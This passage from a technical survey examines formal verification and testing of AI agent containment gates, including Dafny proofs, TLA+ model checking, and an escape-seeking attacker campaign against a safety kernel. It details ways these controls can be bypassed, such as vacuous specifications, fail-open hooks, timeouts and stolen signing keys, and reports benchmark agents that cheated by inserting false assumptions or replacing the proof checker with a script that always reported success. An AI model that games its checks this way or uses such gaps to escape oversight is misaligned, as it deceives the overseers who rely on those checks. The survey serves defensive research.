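- **Vacuity:** the pipeline removes nearly all of the strengthened invariant and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demands nothing.
- **Discrimination:** a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file. Verification must again fail.

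The last two checks use broken variants of the proof. Neither changes the policy or the running program, so neither can show that the policy is the right one. According to the paper's description of the phases, Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the proof and inserts the errors. If it chooses an error that is easy to detect, passing the check means little. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes an AI-written check that was supposed to detect differences between files but had the wrong file names and compared nothing. The agent that combined the parts noticed and reported the mistake. The paper concludes that only checks an agent cannot influence count as evidence about its work.

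### The safety condition about an empty list

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, with and without the barrier, for a total of four runs. Every part of every run passed the three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verifying one path through an agent's graph took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Each run used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens than runs with it.

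One agent read files, which the template already covered. Removing the barrier made little difference. The specification gained an extra condition about the history, a more specific starting node and comments citing lines of the code, but it was not a tautology.

The other agent looked up documents to answer questions and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template had fields for tool calls and permitted tools but none for documents. With the barrier, Claude used the tool fields for documents instead, so "every tool call is on the list" meant "every document read is on the list". This does restrict the agent, but someone still has to confirm that the renamed fields correspond to the right parts of the program.

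Without the barrier, Claude could see that the agent's documents were not tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The list was always empty, so even an agent that read forbidden documents would have satisfied the condition that every recorded tool call is permitted. The specification still passed all three checks. The broken variants failed as they should, because they damaged other parts of the proof, such as its bookkeeping.

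The example proves that the checks can miss an empty safety condition. It is much weaker evidence that the barrier prevents such conditions, because it includes only one run with the barrier and one without.

Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) used a similar test on access rules and found 12 of 113 formal clauses vacuous. One clause restricted "registered private receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney's check would catch the empty list of tool calls but not a missing rule. If the document agent had also used a calculator, the list would not have been empty, and the check could have passed with the documents still unprotected.

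A specification can also impose a restriction that is too weak. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it allowed 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier can accept a program even when little has been proved about it. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for writing programs in Dafny, and tested it on a set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any formal statement of what the result must be, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a statement without such a reference may still be meaningful.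 Every verified program in their own system has such a reference, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests.

### Does a universal proof include what a test covers?

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody tested. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, as Ray's calibrated threshold does. A universal guarantee covers every value of the action type. In their ranking, each level's set of scenarios contains the previous level's. Their table lists red teaming and sandboxing as empirical, training an AI to behave well as distributional, and only containment verification as universal.

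The proof at the universal level covers every sequence of typed actions, including any that testers try. It starts once the parser has produced an Action and ends at the modelled event, so it doesn't cover attacks in which a tester makes the language model produce text that the parser misreads, puts a symbolic link in the workspace, or exploits a bug in Python. Tests cover only a few sequences of actions, but they run them through the parser, the compiled code and the operating system, so they can include attacks that the proof leaves out.

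Wu and colleagues provide evidence that tests add more to a proof when the formal model of a program's environment leaves more out. Their agents produced 100 short terminal programs that Dafny verified against fixed safety rules, but only 82 passed independent security tests. The 18 failures mostly involved privileged access and operations that overlap in time, because the model left out some of the relevant effects. All 100 of their verified programs for graphics processors passed the independent tests, which measured properties that the model did include.

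The lower part of the ranking has a similar problem. A guarantee that at most 1% of inputs from some distribution will fail doesn't establish whether any particular input will, but testing that input does. Sandboxes are ranked according to common products, not the limits of the method. The seL4 developers proved integrity for every program the kernel runs, which is a universal guarantee about isolation.

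Moon and Varshney's own comparison with sandboxes is more careful than the ranking. They call containment verification stronger for threats that pass through the typed interface, and leave bugs below that interface to other defences. They also ran the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler's output, but the record doesn't show what effects those events had. For example, it would list the read of Ana's diary through a symbolic link as a permitted read.

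Moon and Varshney respond to the gaps by combining the verified framework with sandboxing, review of the connecting code, and red teaming. A sandbox can help make one of the theorem's assumptions true by closing the agent's other routes to files and the network, as seL4 did for the drone monitor DATUM. The framework also helps protect the sandbox, because an agent limited to a few typed actions has fewer ways to attack it. As a reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, they cite Copy Fail, a flaw present in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. But the two layers can fail together, because an attacker who takes over the kernel can also change the verified framework in memory.

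Red teams can concentrate on the parts that the proof doesn't cover and that haven't been tested by long use. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up in its products, while a network filter it had built itself failed. In a PocketFlow deployment, the newly written parts would include the parser, the code that delivers actions and the tools. Testers could feed malformed text to the parser, replace files with links during a read, and compare the framework's records with what the operating system did.

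## Searching every state of a small model: the Antahkarana runtime

Moon and Varshney had to strengthen their invariant before Dafny could prove it. A model checker doesn't require this step if the model has few enough reachable states, because it can test the original invariant in every one. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this method to Antahkarana, an open runtime for AI agents that learn and can change their own rules.

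### A token for every action

When an agent proposes an action, Antahkarana's gate, which Soni calls the control ring, checks the type of action and a score for how unfamiliar and risky the action seems. The gate returns one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. Only "allow" produces a token, a record that authorises one particular action and is signed with a secret key. The central invariant is that no action reaches a tool without a matching, unexpired, single-use token issued by an "allow" verdict.

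Soni checks this as two numbered invariants. INV-1 requires a matching token issued in the same tick, the runtime's unit of time, and INV-5 forbids using a token twice. A third invariant, INV-4, applies when the supervisor, a program that can pause or kill an agent, issues such an order. The agent must do nothing in any tick after the order takes effect.

None of these invariants requires the "allow" decision to be right. If the scoring function gives a harmful email a low score, the gate issues a token and the email goes out, but all three invariants still hold. The scoring function is outside the model, so only tests can examine it. Soni ran 500 cases, 432 of them prompt injection attacks, with a 7-billion-parameter language model drafting the actions. The runtime blocked all 432 attacks, though such a count proves little by itself, as a later section explains. Soni does not report how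 many of the other 68 cases went through, so the gate's false-block rate is unknown.

### Visiting every state

A toy version with one agent and one email shows how the search works. It has six states.

| State | Steps from the start | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | The agent proposes the email → Waiting |
| Waiting | 1 | The gate allows it → Token live; the gate refuses → Refused |
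| Refused | 2 | Nothing |
| Token live | 2 | The tool sends the email → Sent; time runs out → Expired |
| Sent | 3 | Nothing |
| Expired | 3 | Nothing |

Breadth-first search starts at Idle and keeps a queue of states whose next steps it has not yet followed. It takes the state at the front of the queue, follows every possible step from it, tests the invariant in each new state, and adds that state to the back. It skips states it has already visited, so the queue eventually empties and the search stops. In this model, the search visits all six states, and the email goes out only from Token live.

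Suppose a programming mistake lets the tool send a proposed email without checking for a token. The model gains a seventh state, "Sent without a token", which the system can reach from Waiting, Refused or Expired. Breadth-first search visits states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is the nearest. It reports two steps, in which the agent proposes the email and the tool sends it. A search that followed one path to its end before trying another might report four steps, in which the agent proposes the email, the gate allows it, the token expires and the tool sends the email anyway. An engineer could then waste time looking for a fault in the expiry code.

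Soni's model has the same structure but adds ticks, the different verdicts and the supervisor's orders. It has 291 reachable states, and INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5 hold in all of them. The search program is ordinary code that finishes in seconds, so it runs automatically whenever the developers change the runtime.

Soni also published the model in TLA+, a language that Lamport designed for describing systems as states and steps. A TLA+ description has one formula for the possible starting states and another for the permitted steps. A prime marks a variable's new value, so a payment of *a* is written *spent*′ = *spent* + *a*. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, can search the states such a description allows, so outsiders can check the result without relying on Soni's search program.

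### Making the checker fail

A checker can report no violations because the system is correct or because the check is faulty. The search might stop early, the formula for the invariant might be true of any possible state, or the model might leave out the dangerous step. Someone who has only seen the checker pass cannot tell these cases apart. Soni therefore built a broken variant of the model for each of the three invariants, which permits the step that the invariant forbids.

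| Broken variant | Invariant | Steps to the nearest violation |
|---|---|---|
| A tool acts without a token | INV-1 | 4 |
| An agent acts after the supervisor has stopped it | INV-4 | 8 |
| A tool accepts the same token twice | INV-5 | 5 |

The search caught all three, and the test suite will fail if a later change stops it from catching them. The variant with the reused token also rules out one way the invariants could be vacuous. A token can't be reused until the gate has issued one, so the model must be able to reach an "allow" decision.

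Other developers use similar checks. According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, many of the AI agent's TLA+ models have a "negative" counterpart that must produce a violation. One pair covers tokens that stop anyone from replaying a user's approval of a command. Another covers a limit on pending requests to connect with the agent. Its negative version separates the check from the update, which recreates the payment gate's race. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), which describes another gate for agents, adds an invariant that the model must contain at least one request the gate denies.

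Broken variants show only that the checker detects the mistakes somebody thought of, not that the model includes every route to a tool.

### Replaying real runs in the model

A search of the model is useful only if the running code behaves like the model. Soni tests this by trace conformance, which replays recorded runs of the code through the model step by step. If a run contains a step that the model does not allow, the automatic tests fail, and the developers have to correct either the code or the model.

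The model accepted one million synthetic legal traces and rejected a trace that Soni had written to bypass the gate. This shows that the model allows the kinds of legal run that the trace generator produces, and that the replay can reject an illegal trace. It does not show that the code produces only legal runs, since a program generated these traces to be legal. If the generator and the model contain the same error about what is legal, more traces won't reveal it. Recorded runs from live use are better evidence, but they contain only what the code records, so they would miss a tool call that escaped both the gate and the log.

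Each invariant also has a monitor in the live system that checks a sample of events. Sampling is more likely to catch a fault that recurs. A monitor that checked one action in 100 would have a 1% chance of detecting a single violation, but a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 300 violations. Even then, it would detect the violation only after the action had happened. Soni acknowledges that replay and monitoring reduce the gap between model and code but do not eliminate it.

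### Replaying violations against real software

AgentRFC, the project of Zheng and Zhang, works in the opposite direction, from violations that TLC finds in models of agent protocols to tests of live software. Three of its eleven invariants have simple formulas:

- **Delegation:** the powers that agent A passes to agent B are a subset of the powers A originally had.
- **Audit:** in every state, there are at least as many audit records as messages.
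- **Credentials:** if a session is closed, its credentials are revoked.

The other eight require verifiable identities, protection against forged lists of tools, system prompts that outside text cannot change, explicit consent for sensitive operations, restrictive behaviour after errors, well-formed messages, rules for every stage of a session, and security that still holds when engineers connect protocols. Some of the formulas are weaker than the principles behind them. For example, two audit records for one message and none for the next would satisfy the audit formula.

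TLC stops at the first violation it finds, so Zheng and Zhang ran it separately for each invariant. They also labelled each step in a model as normal operation, an accident such as an expired credential, or an attack, so each trace shows whether the violation needs an attacker. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools, the credential rule fails without an attacker because the credential stays valid after the session closes. A small program called an adapter replays such a trace by turning each step into a real call, and the test then checks the same invariant on the live software.

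Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on the official software for two protocols. They reported that they confirmed violations, but withheld most details until they had informed the developers. They did report that MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output (remove harmful content from it), and that the official development kit did not do this at all.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, a follow-up by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), extended the work to 80 tests. Five hidden instructions passed through the MCP development kit unchanged. Nine of ten findings from the model of MCP and A2A, a protocol for delegating tasks between agents, also appeared in the software. The tenth was a gap in how MCP handles sessions, but the web transport layer underneath compensated for it, so users of that transport did not face the flaw.

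Tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings about the protocols' specifications. Some tests inspected source code for a missing safeguard instead of replaying a trace. Zheng and colleagues chose the principles themselves, and many failures concern protections that the protocol never guaranteed. Only a few, such as the failure to sanitise tool output, break a protocol's own rules.

Replay needs a violation to start from, so it cannot confirm a model that passes. But Soni's broken variants produce traces of 4, 5 and 8 steps, and developers could turn each into an attack on the real runtime, for instance by presenting a used token to a tool. *Agent Control Protocol* similarly turns the invariants in its TLA+ model into test cases for the running gate.

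### What a small model leaves out

The number of states grows quickly with the size of the model. Two independent copies of the six-state toy have 36 combined states, and ten copies have about 60 million. *Agent Control Protocol* reports that adding its monitor's records to the model would double the number of states for each of *N* items. At *N* = 20, the number of states would grow by a factor of about a million, which the protocol's developers judged impractical.

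Engineers therefore search small instances, relying on the small-scope hypothesis that most design errors already appear in models with few agents, messages and other parts. The reasoning is that an error usually needs only a few participants acting in an unfortunate order, and further participants mostly repeat what the existing ones can do. Zheng and colleagues chose their limits on this basis. One attack they studied needs only a tool that fetches a web page and one that reads a file, so adding a hundred more tools would not make it easier to find.

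This is a good reason to expect a small search to find errors, but it can miss some. The payment gate's race, for example, appeared with four requests but not with three. Errors that appear when a counter fills up or a total passes a limit are especially likely to need a larger instance. Soni gives the number of states but not the number of agents, actions and ticks that produced them, so a reader must examine the released code to judge which errors the search could have missed.

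A search also misses problems that depend on something the model leaves out. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a gate that prevents a language model from writing forbidden actions. TLC found no violations in 324 states, with three possible actions and up to five versions of the policy. Sharma relies on the small-scope hypothesis but notes that the model has only one agent and omits realistic conflicts between policy updates. Adding more policy versions to that model would not allow a search to find a race between two agents.

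### Removing the bound by induction

An inductive proof can cover any number of agents, tokens and ticks. For a given action, let *allowed* be the number of times the gate has allowed it, *live* the number of unused, unexpired tokens for it, and *done* the number of times a tool has carried it out. The aim is to prove that *done* ≤ *allowed*.

As with the payment gate, the proof needs a stronger statement, *done* + *live* ≤ *allowed*. All three start at 0. An "allow" decision adds 1 to both *allowed* and *live*, a tool's action moves 1 from *live* to *done*, and an expiry lowers *live* by 1. Every step therefore preserves the statement, however large the system is. Since *live* is never negative, it follows that *done* ≤ *allowed*.

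Like the first proof about the payment gate, this proof does not cover a race in which two tools both read a token before either marks it as used. Induction removes the limit on size, but the proof still depends on every simplification in the model.

Soni and Sharma both plan inductive proofs, and Sharma expects the work to take months. AI may shorten that. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 70 properties of TLA+ models to prove, and the best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. One accepted proof concerns Raft, a method servers use to choose a leader. To show that two servers never lead in the same term, the agent proved a stronger invariant, that every leader has votes from a majority and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a voter, so a term can have only one leader.

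To find such invariants, an agent can start TLC from states that satisfy a proposed invariant, including states the system never reaches, and search for a step that breaks it. Each failure suggests what to add to the invariant. Some agents tried to cheat. One added a false assumption from which anything follows, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues prevent this by fixing the statement to be proved and rechecking each proof in a clean environment.

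Two other projects already have proofs without a size limit for gates that use tokens. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language for software projects shared by people and AI agents, in which a step can go ahead only with a token recording that its reviewers approved it. The paper proves that its invariants hold in every trace of every well-formed process, but only property-based tests connect this theorem to the program. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), the theorems concern checks in the code that runs, because the developers wrote the agent runtime in Lean. One theorem states that the runtime issues a token at start-up only for a power the agent has been given. No theorem proves that tokens cannot be forged. The build process enforces this instead, so it is part of the trusted base.

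### Six more releases

Soni rechecked the invariants as Antahkarana gained features over six more releases. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and most releases added invariants with their own models and broken variants.

| Addition | Example of a new invariant | States searched | Broken variants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model serving | None | – | – |
| Long-term memory | Deleting a fact deletes everything derived from it | 273 | 4 |
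| Planning agent | Tool calls still need a token | 273 | 5 |
| Declining to answer | Low confidence leads to no answer | Sampled tests instead | 6 |
| Many sub-agents | No sub-agent can widen its own permissions | 148 | 15 |
| Self-improvement | A change needs a verified gain | 72 | 5 |
| Control of what the system learns | Nothing it produces leaves for an outside host | 8 | 2 |

The last two rows belong to the same release. Soni's main result is that the original invariants, INV-1 to INV-6, held throughout without any change, but Soni reports search results for only three of the six. Searching an unchanged model again also always gives the same answer, even if the code has changed, so the repeated searches provide little evidence of whether new features weakened the gate. Most of that evidence has to come from trace conformance and the ordinary tests.

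The additions also have separate models, so no search covers their interactions. Every search in the table could miss an error that requires both a sub-agent and a memory deletion. Zheng and colleagues found that such gaps matter when protocols are combined. In their models of eight combinations, 30 of 43 security requirements failed.

Under one of Soni's rules, the runtime can make its own policy stricter by itself, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. In a demonstration, the runtime lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. A gate that kept tightening could end up refusing everything without breaking a safety invariant. Soni's safeguard is to test each proposed change on recorded cases for both missed detections and false alarms, so the gate's usefulness depends on how well those cases represent real work.

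Soni calls the results "self-graded" because every number comes from the project's own tests. To address this, Soni planned a live deployment with pass marks fixed in advance and a public challenge in which outsiders attack the runtime. Neither was complete when the paper appeared in July 2026.

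## One decision function proved and one adversary run: the Unfireable Safety Kernel

Before Soni's public challenge, the developers of the Unfireable Safety Kernel built their own attacker, a program that kept trying to rewrite the rules and software that constrained it. They also proved that one function in the code they ship obeys its rules for every possible input. The proof and the attack concern different failures.

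Dobrin and Chmiel of ARYA Labs released the kernel as open-source software in June 2026. It controls the company's AI system, which proposes and applies changes to its own components. *ARYA* (2026), a paper about that system, sums up the principle behind the kernel's name as "You Can't Fire the Safety Guy". Dobrin argues in *Escaping Execution*, published in the newsletter Silicon Sands News, that most safety products for agents work only if the agent or the software running it calls them. The newsletter discloses that Dobrin founded ARYA Labs and so has an interest in the argument.

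### A separate process that must approve each action

The kernel's design rests on four required properties:

- **Separate process:** the kernel runs outside the agent's process, so an agent that corrupts its own memory cannot alter it.
- **Only path:** every consequential action must pass through the kernel before it takes effect. This is complete mediation.
- **Fail-closed:** a request that the kernel cannot check is refused, and an agent that cannot reach the kernel does not run.
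- **Externally signed log:** the kernel's decisions go into a signed log that outsiders can check without trusting the operator. Deleting an entry changes a fingerprint of the whole log, so anyone who kept the old fingerprint can detect the deletion.

The kernel cannot supply the second property by itself. Whoever installs it has to place it at four points between the agent and the world, and an installation that omits any of them fails a checklist. A background program looks for actions that did not pass through the expected points, but it finds them only afterwards. For agents written in Python, the developers provide a hook that reports to the kernel whenever the program loads or compiles new code. That hook runs inside the process it watches, so it lacks the protection the first property is meant to provide.

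### What failing closed costs

Failing open, the opposite of failing closed, means permitting actions when the checking software breaks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds a third label, "unevaluated", for actions without a verdict. Counting them as compliant overstates a system's reliability, and counting them as violations understates it.

Some gates fail open by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a script called a hook that runs before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the call, but the call goes ahead if the hook exits with any other error code. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a bug in the hook can let through the action it was supposed to stop.

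Failing closed does not help when the checker runs but gives the wrong answer. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate that uses a language model to score tool calls. If the model is unavailable, the gate denies every call on the system until the model recovers. A confident but wrong score does not trigger the fail-closed rule, so other defences have to catch the error.

The drawback is reduced availability. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the policy engine a single point of failure and recommends backup copies and health monitoring. In the system that Sharma describes, an attacker can also halt every agent that depends on a central authority by keeping the connection to that authority cut.

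After an outage in June 2025, Google chose the opposite approach for Service Control, the software that checks quotas and other policies for requests to its cloud services. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had added a new quota check without proper error handling. The faulty code first ran two weeks later, when a policy change triggered it. Ventrata, a travel software company affected by the outage, reproduces Google's plan to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails. Failing open is reasonable if an unchecked request does little harm and an outage affects many customers, but an unchecked request at the payment gate could empty the account.

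Refusing every action can be dangerous when a machine is moving. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) concluded that a small kernel can guarantee that a system won't commit certain faults of commission, or harmful actions. A robot that fails to stop commits a fault of omission, which refusals cannot prevent. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore fails closed for ordinary robot actions but allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip, to be authorised in advance. The paper also warns against letting a controller carry out the language model's raw command because the gate has crashed.

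### A theorem checked by a solver

The first of the kernel's two machine checks uses Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for counterexamples to a claim much as Cedar Analysis does. For the payment gate, it would search for amounts where *spent* + *a* ≤ 100 but the new total, *spent* + *a*, is above 100. No such amounts exist, so the claim holds for all amounts, without the size limit of an exhaustive search.

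The kernel's theorem concerns a symbolic model of the gate, with σ standing for any state of that model:

∀σ. (gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ)) ⟹ (allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ))

A gate set to fail closed lets an action through only if the kernel returned "allow" and there was no communication error. Z3 searched for a state that violates this rule and proved that the model has none.

To show that the theorem is not vacuous, the developers added a second check, in which Z3 confirmed that the model can reach a fail-open configuration. An "if–then" statement is vacuous when its "if" part is never true, a defect that *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) calls antecedent failure.

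The theorem's "if" part requires the gate to let an action through while set to fail closed, so the second check, which finds a fail-open state, does not show that this part can be true. If a modelling mistake made the gate refuse everything whenever it was set to fail closed, the theorem would hold because no action got through in that setting, and the second check would still succeed because the fail-open setting would still exist. *Enhancing the Alloy Analyzer with Patterns of Analysis* describes a more direct method, which is to use the solver to check separately whether the "if" part can be true. For the kernel, the solver would search for a state in which a fail-closed gate lets an action through.

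The second check is still useful if it finds a fail-open gate that lets an action through after a communication error. That would show that the model can represent the danger and that the theorem is false without the condition about the setting. In that respect the check resembles Soni's broken variants. The developers also report vacuity checks for the field-specific gates, which may cover the missing case.

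Checks that pass because they find nothing to test are a practical problem. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the gates that decide whether an agent has finished its task and found 47 with such flaws in code that had already shipped and passed review. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of genuine references, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that was not on the list.

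### Twelve cases in the production code

Z3's result applies to a model, which may differ from the software. For the second machine check, the developers ran Kani, which checks Rust source code, on a function that the kernel's production software calls.

The function decides whether a call to the safety kernel may proceed. It is part of a circuit breaker, a common device for blocking calls to a service that keeps failing. While the kernel works, the breaker is "closed" and calls go through, as current does in an electrical circuit. After failures it "opens" and refuses calls for a cooldown period. It then becomes "half-open" and lets one trial call through to test whether the kernel has recovered.

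It has three inputs: the breaker's state, whether the cooldown has ended, and whether a trial call is already under way. These have 3, 2 and 2 possible values, so there are 12 cases.

| Breaker | Condition | Cases | Call may proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Any | 4 | Yes |
| Open | Cooldown not over | 2 | No |
| Open | Cooldown over | 2 | Yes |
| Half-open | No trial call under way | 2 | Yes |
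| Half-open | Trial call under way | 2 | No |

A "yes" only lets the caller put its question to the kernel. The kernel can still refuse the action.

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a check works. The programmer writes a harness, which looks like an ordinary test except that its inputs can take any value of their type. Kani translates the code into a logical formula that is true only if some input breaks an assertion. A solver then either finds such an input, which the programmer can replay as a test, or proves that none exists.

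Loops make this harder because Kani has to write out a fixed number of repetitions, and it adds a check that the number was high enough. If that check passes, the proof is complete for the function and inputs examined, as *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) explains. The formula can still become too large. A short routine for finding the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers needs up to 93 repetitions, and Kani's solver had not finished after an hour. A function that sorts twelve cases avoids the problem.

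Kani verified all four harnesses. Two show that the function refuses calls in the situations marked "no" in the table, and the other two show that it permits calls only in those marked "yes". As the developers describe these properties, a function that refused every call would satisfy all four. They also wrote an ordinary test of all twelve cases, which would catch such a function if it lists the cases where the call should be permitted.

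Kani's "cover" command helps find such problems by checking whether any input allowed by a harness can produce a given situation. Kani (2023) gives an example in which a harness was supposed to check every stretch of a list of numbers. The proof succeeded, but "cover" showed that no stretch could include the whole list. An off-by-one mistake had excluded the last element, so the proof succeeded even for a list whose last element broke the rule. In the safety kernel's harnesses, "cover" could confirm that the function sometimes permits a call.

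The ordinary test covers all twelve cases, so it is as exhaustive as the proof. Kani is more valuable when there are too many inputs to list. Delmas and colleagues report that more than 16 million random tests found no fault in a function from Amazon's networking software, while Kani found one in 20 seconds. In Cedar, Kani found that a text-searching function could crash on characters stored as several bytes. Differential testing against Cedar's formal model had missed this bug.

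The kernel's proof covers the function that the production software calls, whereas Cedar's and PocketFlow's proofs cover separate models that could drift from the production code. But other code computes the function's inputs from a clock and a lock, and an error there would make the function base its decision on wrong inputs. The proof could be extended to code that depends on a clock. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, has a rate limiter that uses one. To check it with Kani, Firecracker's developers replaced the clock with one that could return any sequence of times that never runs backwards. Kani found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%.

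Kani's method does not cover concurrent execution either. Two callers could each read that no trial call was under way before either recorded its own, the same race as in the payment gate. The lock has to prevent this. If it did not, the consequence would be mild, because both callers would still need the kernel's approval.

A more serious concern is that the proved function, the breaker, runs on the client's side of the connection, with the software that calls the kernel. An agent that could rewrite that software could remove the breaker, and the proof would then apply to a function that was no longer in use. The developers classify the point where the application calls the kernel as a protected component, so the guarantee depends on the agent being unable to change that component without the kernel's approval.

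### Four tiers of attack

The developers then tested whether the kernel could stop ARYA's self-improving system from changing its own controls. They ran the attacks on an exact replica of the production system because the real one holds confidential data. The attacker could forge and reuse the operator's authorisation tokens, generate its own signing keys, disguise the names of protected components, and call the kernel from anywhere in the program.

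| Tier | What the attacker faced | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision function within one process | 100 requests | No bypass |
| 2 | The decision code on a clean virtual machine | 102 requests | No bypass |
| 3 | The full application and the compiled kernel | 6,038 requests | No bypass |
| 4 | The full application, from within | 1,000 changes to itself | 704 refused, 296 allowed |
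| 4, with the kill switch on | The same | 300 changes to itself | All refused |

The first three tiers total 6,240 round-trips, each a request and its answer. The developers call all of them adversarial, but they count only 3,015 of the 6,038 in the third tier as forgeries. The other 3,023 seem to be mostly controls. In the controls the developers describe, the kernel carried out a genuine instruction from the operator and refused the same instruction when the kill switch was on. Controls are valuable because a kernel that rejected every signature would also stop every forgery. But they are not attacks, so 6,240 overstates the number of attacks.

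In the fourth tier, the attacker was a program built to escape. It mixed harmless changes to other components with attempts to rewrite the safety policy, the limits on its autonomy, the kernel and the code that calls it. The kernel refused all 704 attempts on protected components and allowed all 296 harmless changes. ARYA's ordinary improvement loop makes about ten changes and stops, so this attacker tested the kernel much more heavily.

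The stated reason for all 704 refusals was that changes to protected components need the operator's signed approval, so the run tested one rule many times. If that rule checks only a request's target and signature, repeating an unsigned attempt on the same component adds little evidence. A later section covers what error rate 704 refusals could rule out.

With the kill switch on, the kernel refused 300 further changes. The 91 harmless ones are the most informative, because the kernel would have allowed changes of that kind with the switch off. It would have refused the other 209 anyway, but would have given a different reason.

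The developers did not test one assumption, which is that the attacker cannot read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the separate program that evaluates policies. An attacker with the key could sign its own approvals, and the kernel would accept them. Whether an agent can reach the key depends on how the operator has set up the machine. A test like the one in the helicopter's camera partition would give the attacker full control of the agent's account on the machine and let it look for the key.

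The campaign also measured the kernel's decisions, not their effects. The 296 harmless changes were approved, but the developers did not confirm that they were then carried out and saved. Similarly, "no escape" means that the kernel never approved a forbidden change. A count of decisions would miss an attacker that overwrote a protected file without requesting approval. Comparing fingerprints of the protected files before and after the campaign would show whether any had changed without approval.

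*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such results by reporting every result of zero with the exact number of trials and leaving claims about all possible cases to proofs. The kernel's developers similarly describe their count as evidence about the types of attack they tested, not as proof that no attack can succeed. They also acknowledge that no outside red team has examined a live installation.

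### Why the proofs and the campaign do not confirm each other

Both proofs mainly concern failure. They show that a communication error does not turn into permission and that the breaker refuses calls when it should. The campaign tested whether the kernel, while running and responding, would approve a change that the operator had not authorised.

If the code that checks signatures accepted any signature of the right length, forged approvals would work, but both proofs would still succeed because neither examines signatures. If the client instead treated a timeout as an approval, a working kernel would still refuse all 704 attempts and the campaign would find no failures, but the agent could bypass the kernel by making it too slow to answer. The Kani proof would also still succeed, because the function it covers decides before the call.

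Six other tests check that the client refuses when the kernel returns an error, times out, cannot be reached or sends an answer with a forged signature. They would probably catch the timeout bug, but they test particular failures one at a time. Nobody has yet shown what happens when an attacker floods the kernel with requests. The developers list this as open work, including whether the breaker still tracks the kernel's true condition under heavy load. In a brief trial with 100 simultaneous requests, the kernel's performance got worse.

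One way to connect the two kinds of evidence is to run the escape-seeking attacker again while someone repeatedly stops the kernel, delays its answers and cuts its connection. Another is to prove a property of the rule that the campaign tested. The developers could move the decision about protected components into a small function, as they did for the breaker, and have Kani check that it never approves a protected change without a valid signature. They propose extending the method this way. So far they have tested but not proved the code for signatures, policies and the log. It is uncertain whether the method scales, but in *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues verified an entire operating-system kernel with little manual proof by designing its interface without unbounded loops or recursion.

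### Nine differences that sampled tests missed

The code that neither proof covers can also change between versions. The developers rewrote the original Python kernel in Rust. Before switching, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions, using the same signing key and a fixed clock. The signed answers were identical byte for byte, apart from four fields such as the time of issue. Both versions also rejected 17 types of attack with the same error messages. Unlike Cedar's model, the Python kernel had no proved properties, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake present in both versions.

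After the switch, the developers kept comparing answers. Each proposed code change triggered a test on a sample of recorded requests. They then added a daily run that sends all 570 requests in the current collection to the live kernel over its real network connection. The first daily run found nine differences that the sampled test had missed, including changed reason codes, different handling of malformed requests, checks in a different order, and changed decisions.

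If each of the nine differences had appeared in only one of the 570 requests, a random sample of 50 would have missed all nine about 43% of the time. Sampling may not be the whole explanation, because the daily run also used the deployed software and its real connection, which may have caused some of the differences.

The developers traced the differences to faults in how the Rust version handled requests, recorded answers that were out of date, and errors in the Rust code's logic. They do not say how many differences had each cause or whether any turned a refusal into an approval. The same daily run could replay the campaign's 3,015 forgeries, so a later version that accepted one would fail the next day.

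## Scenario suites that remove a rule or look for a way around it

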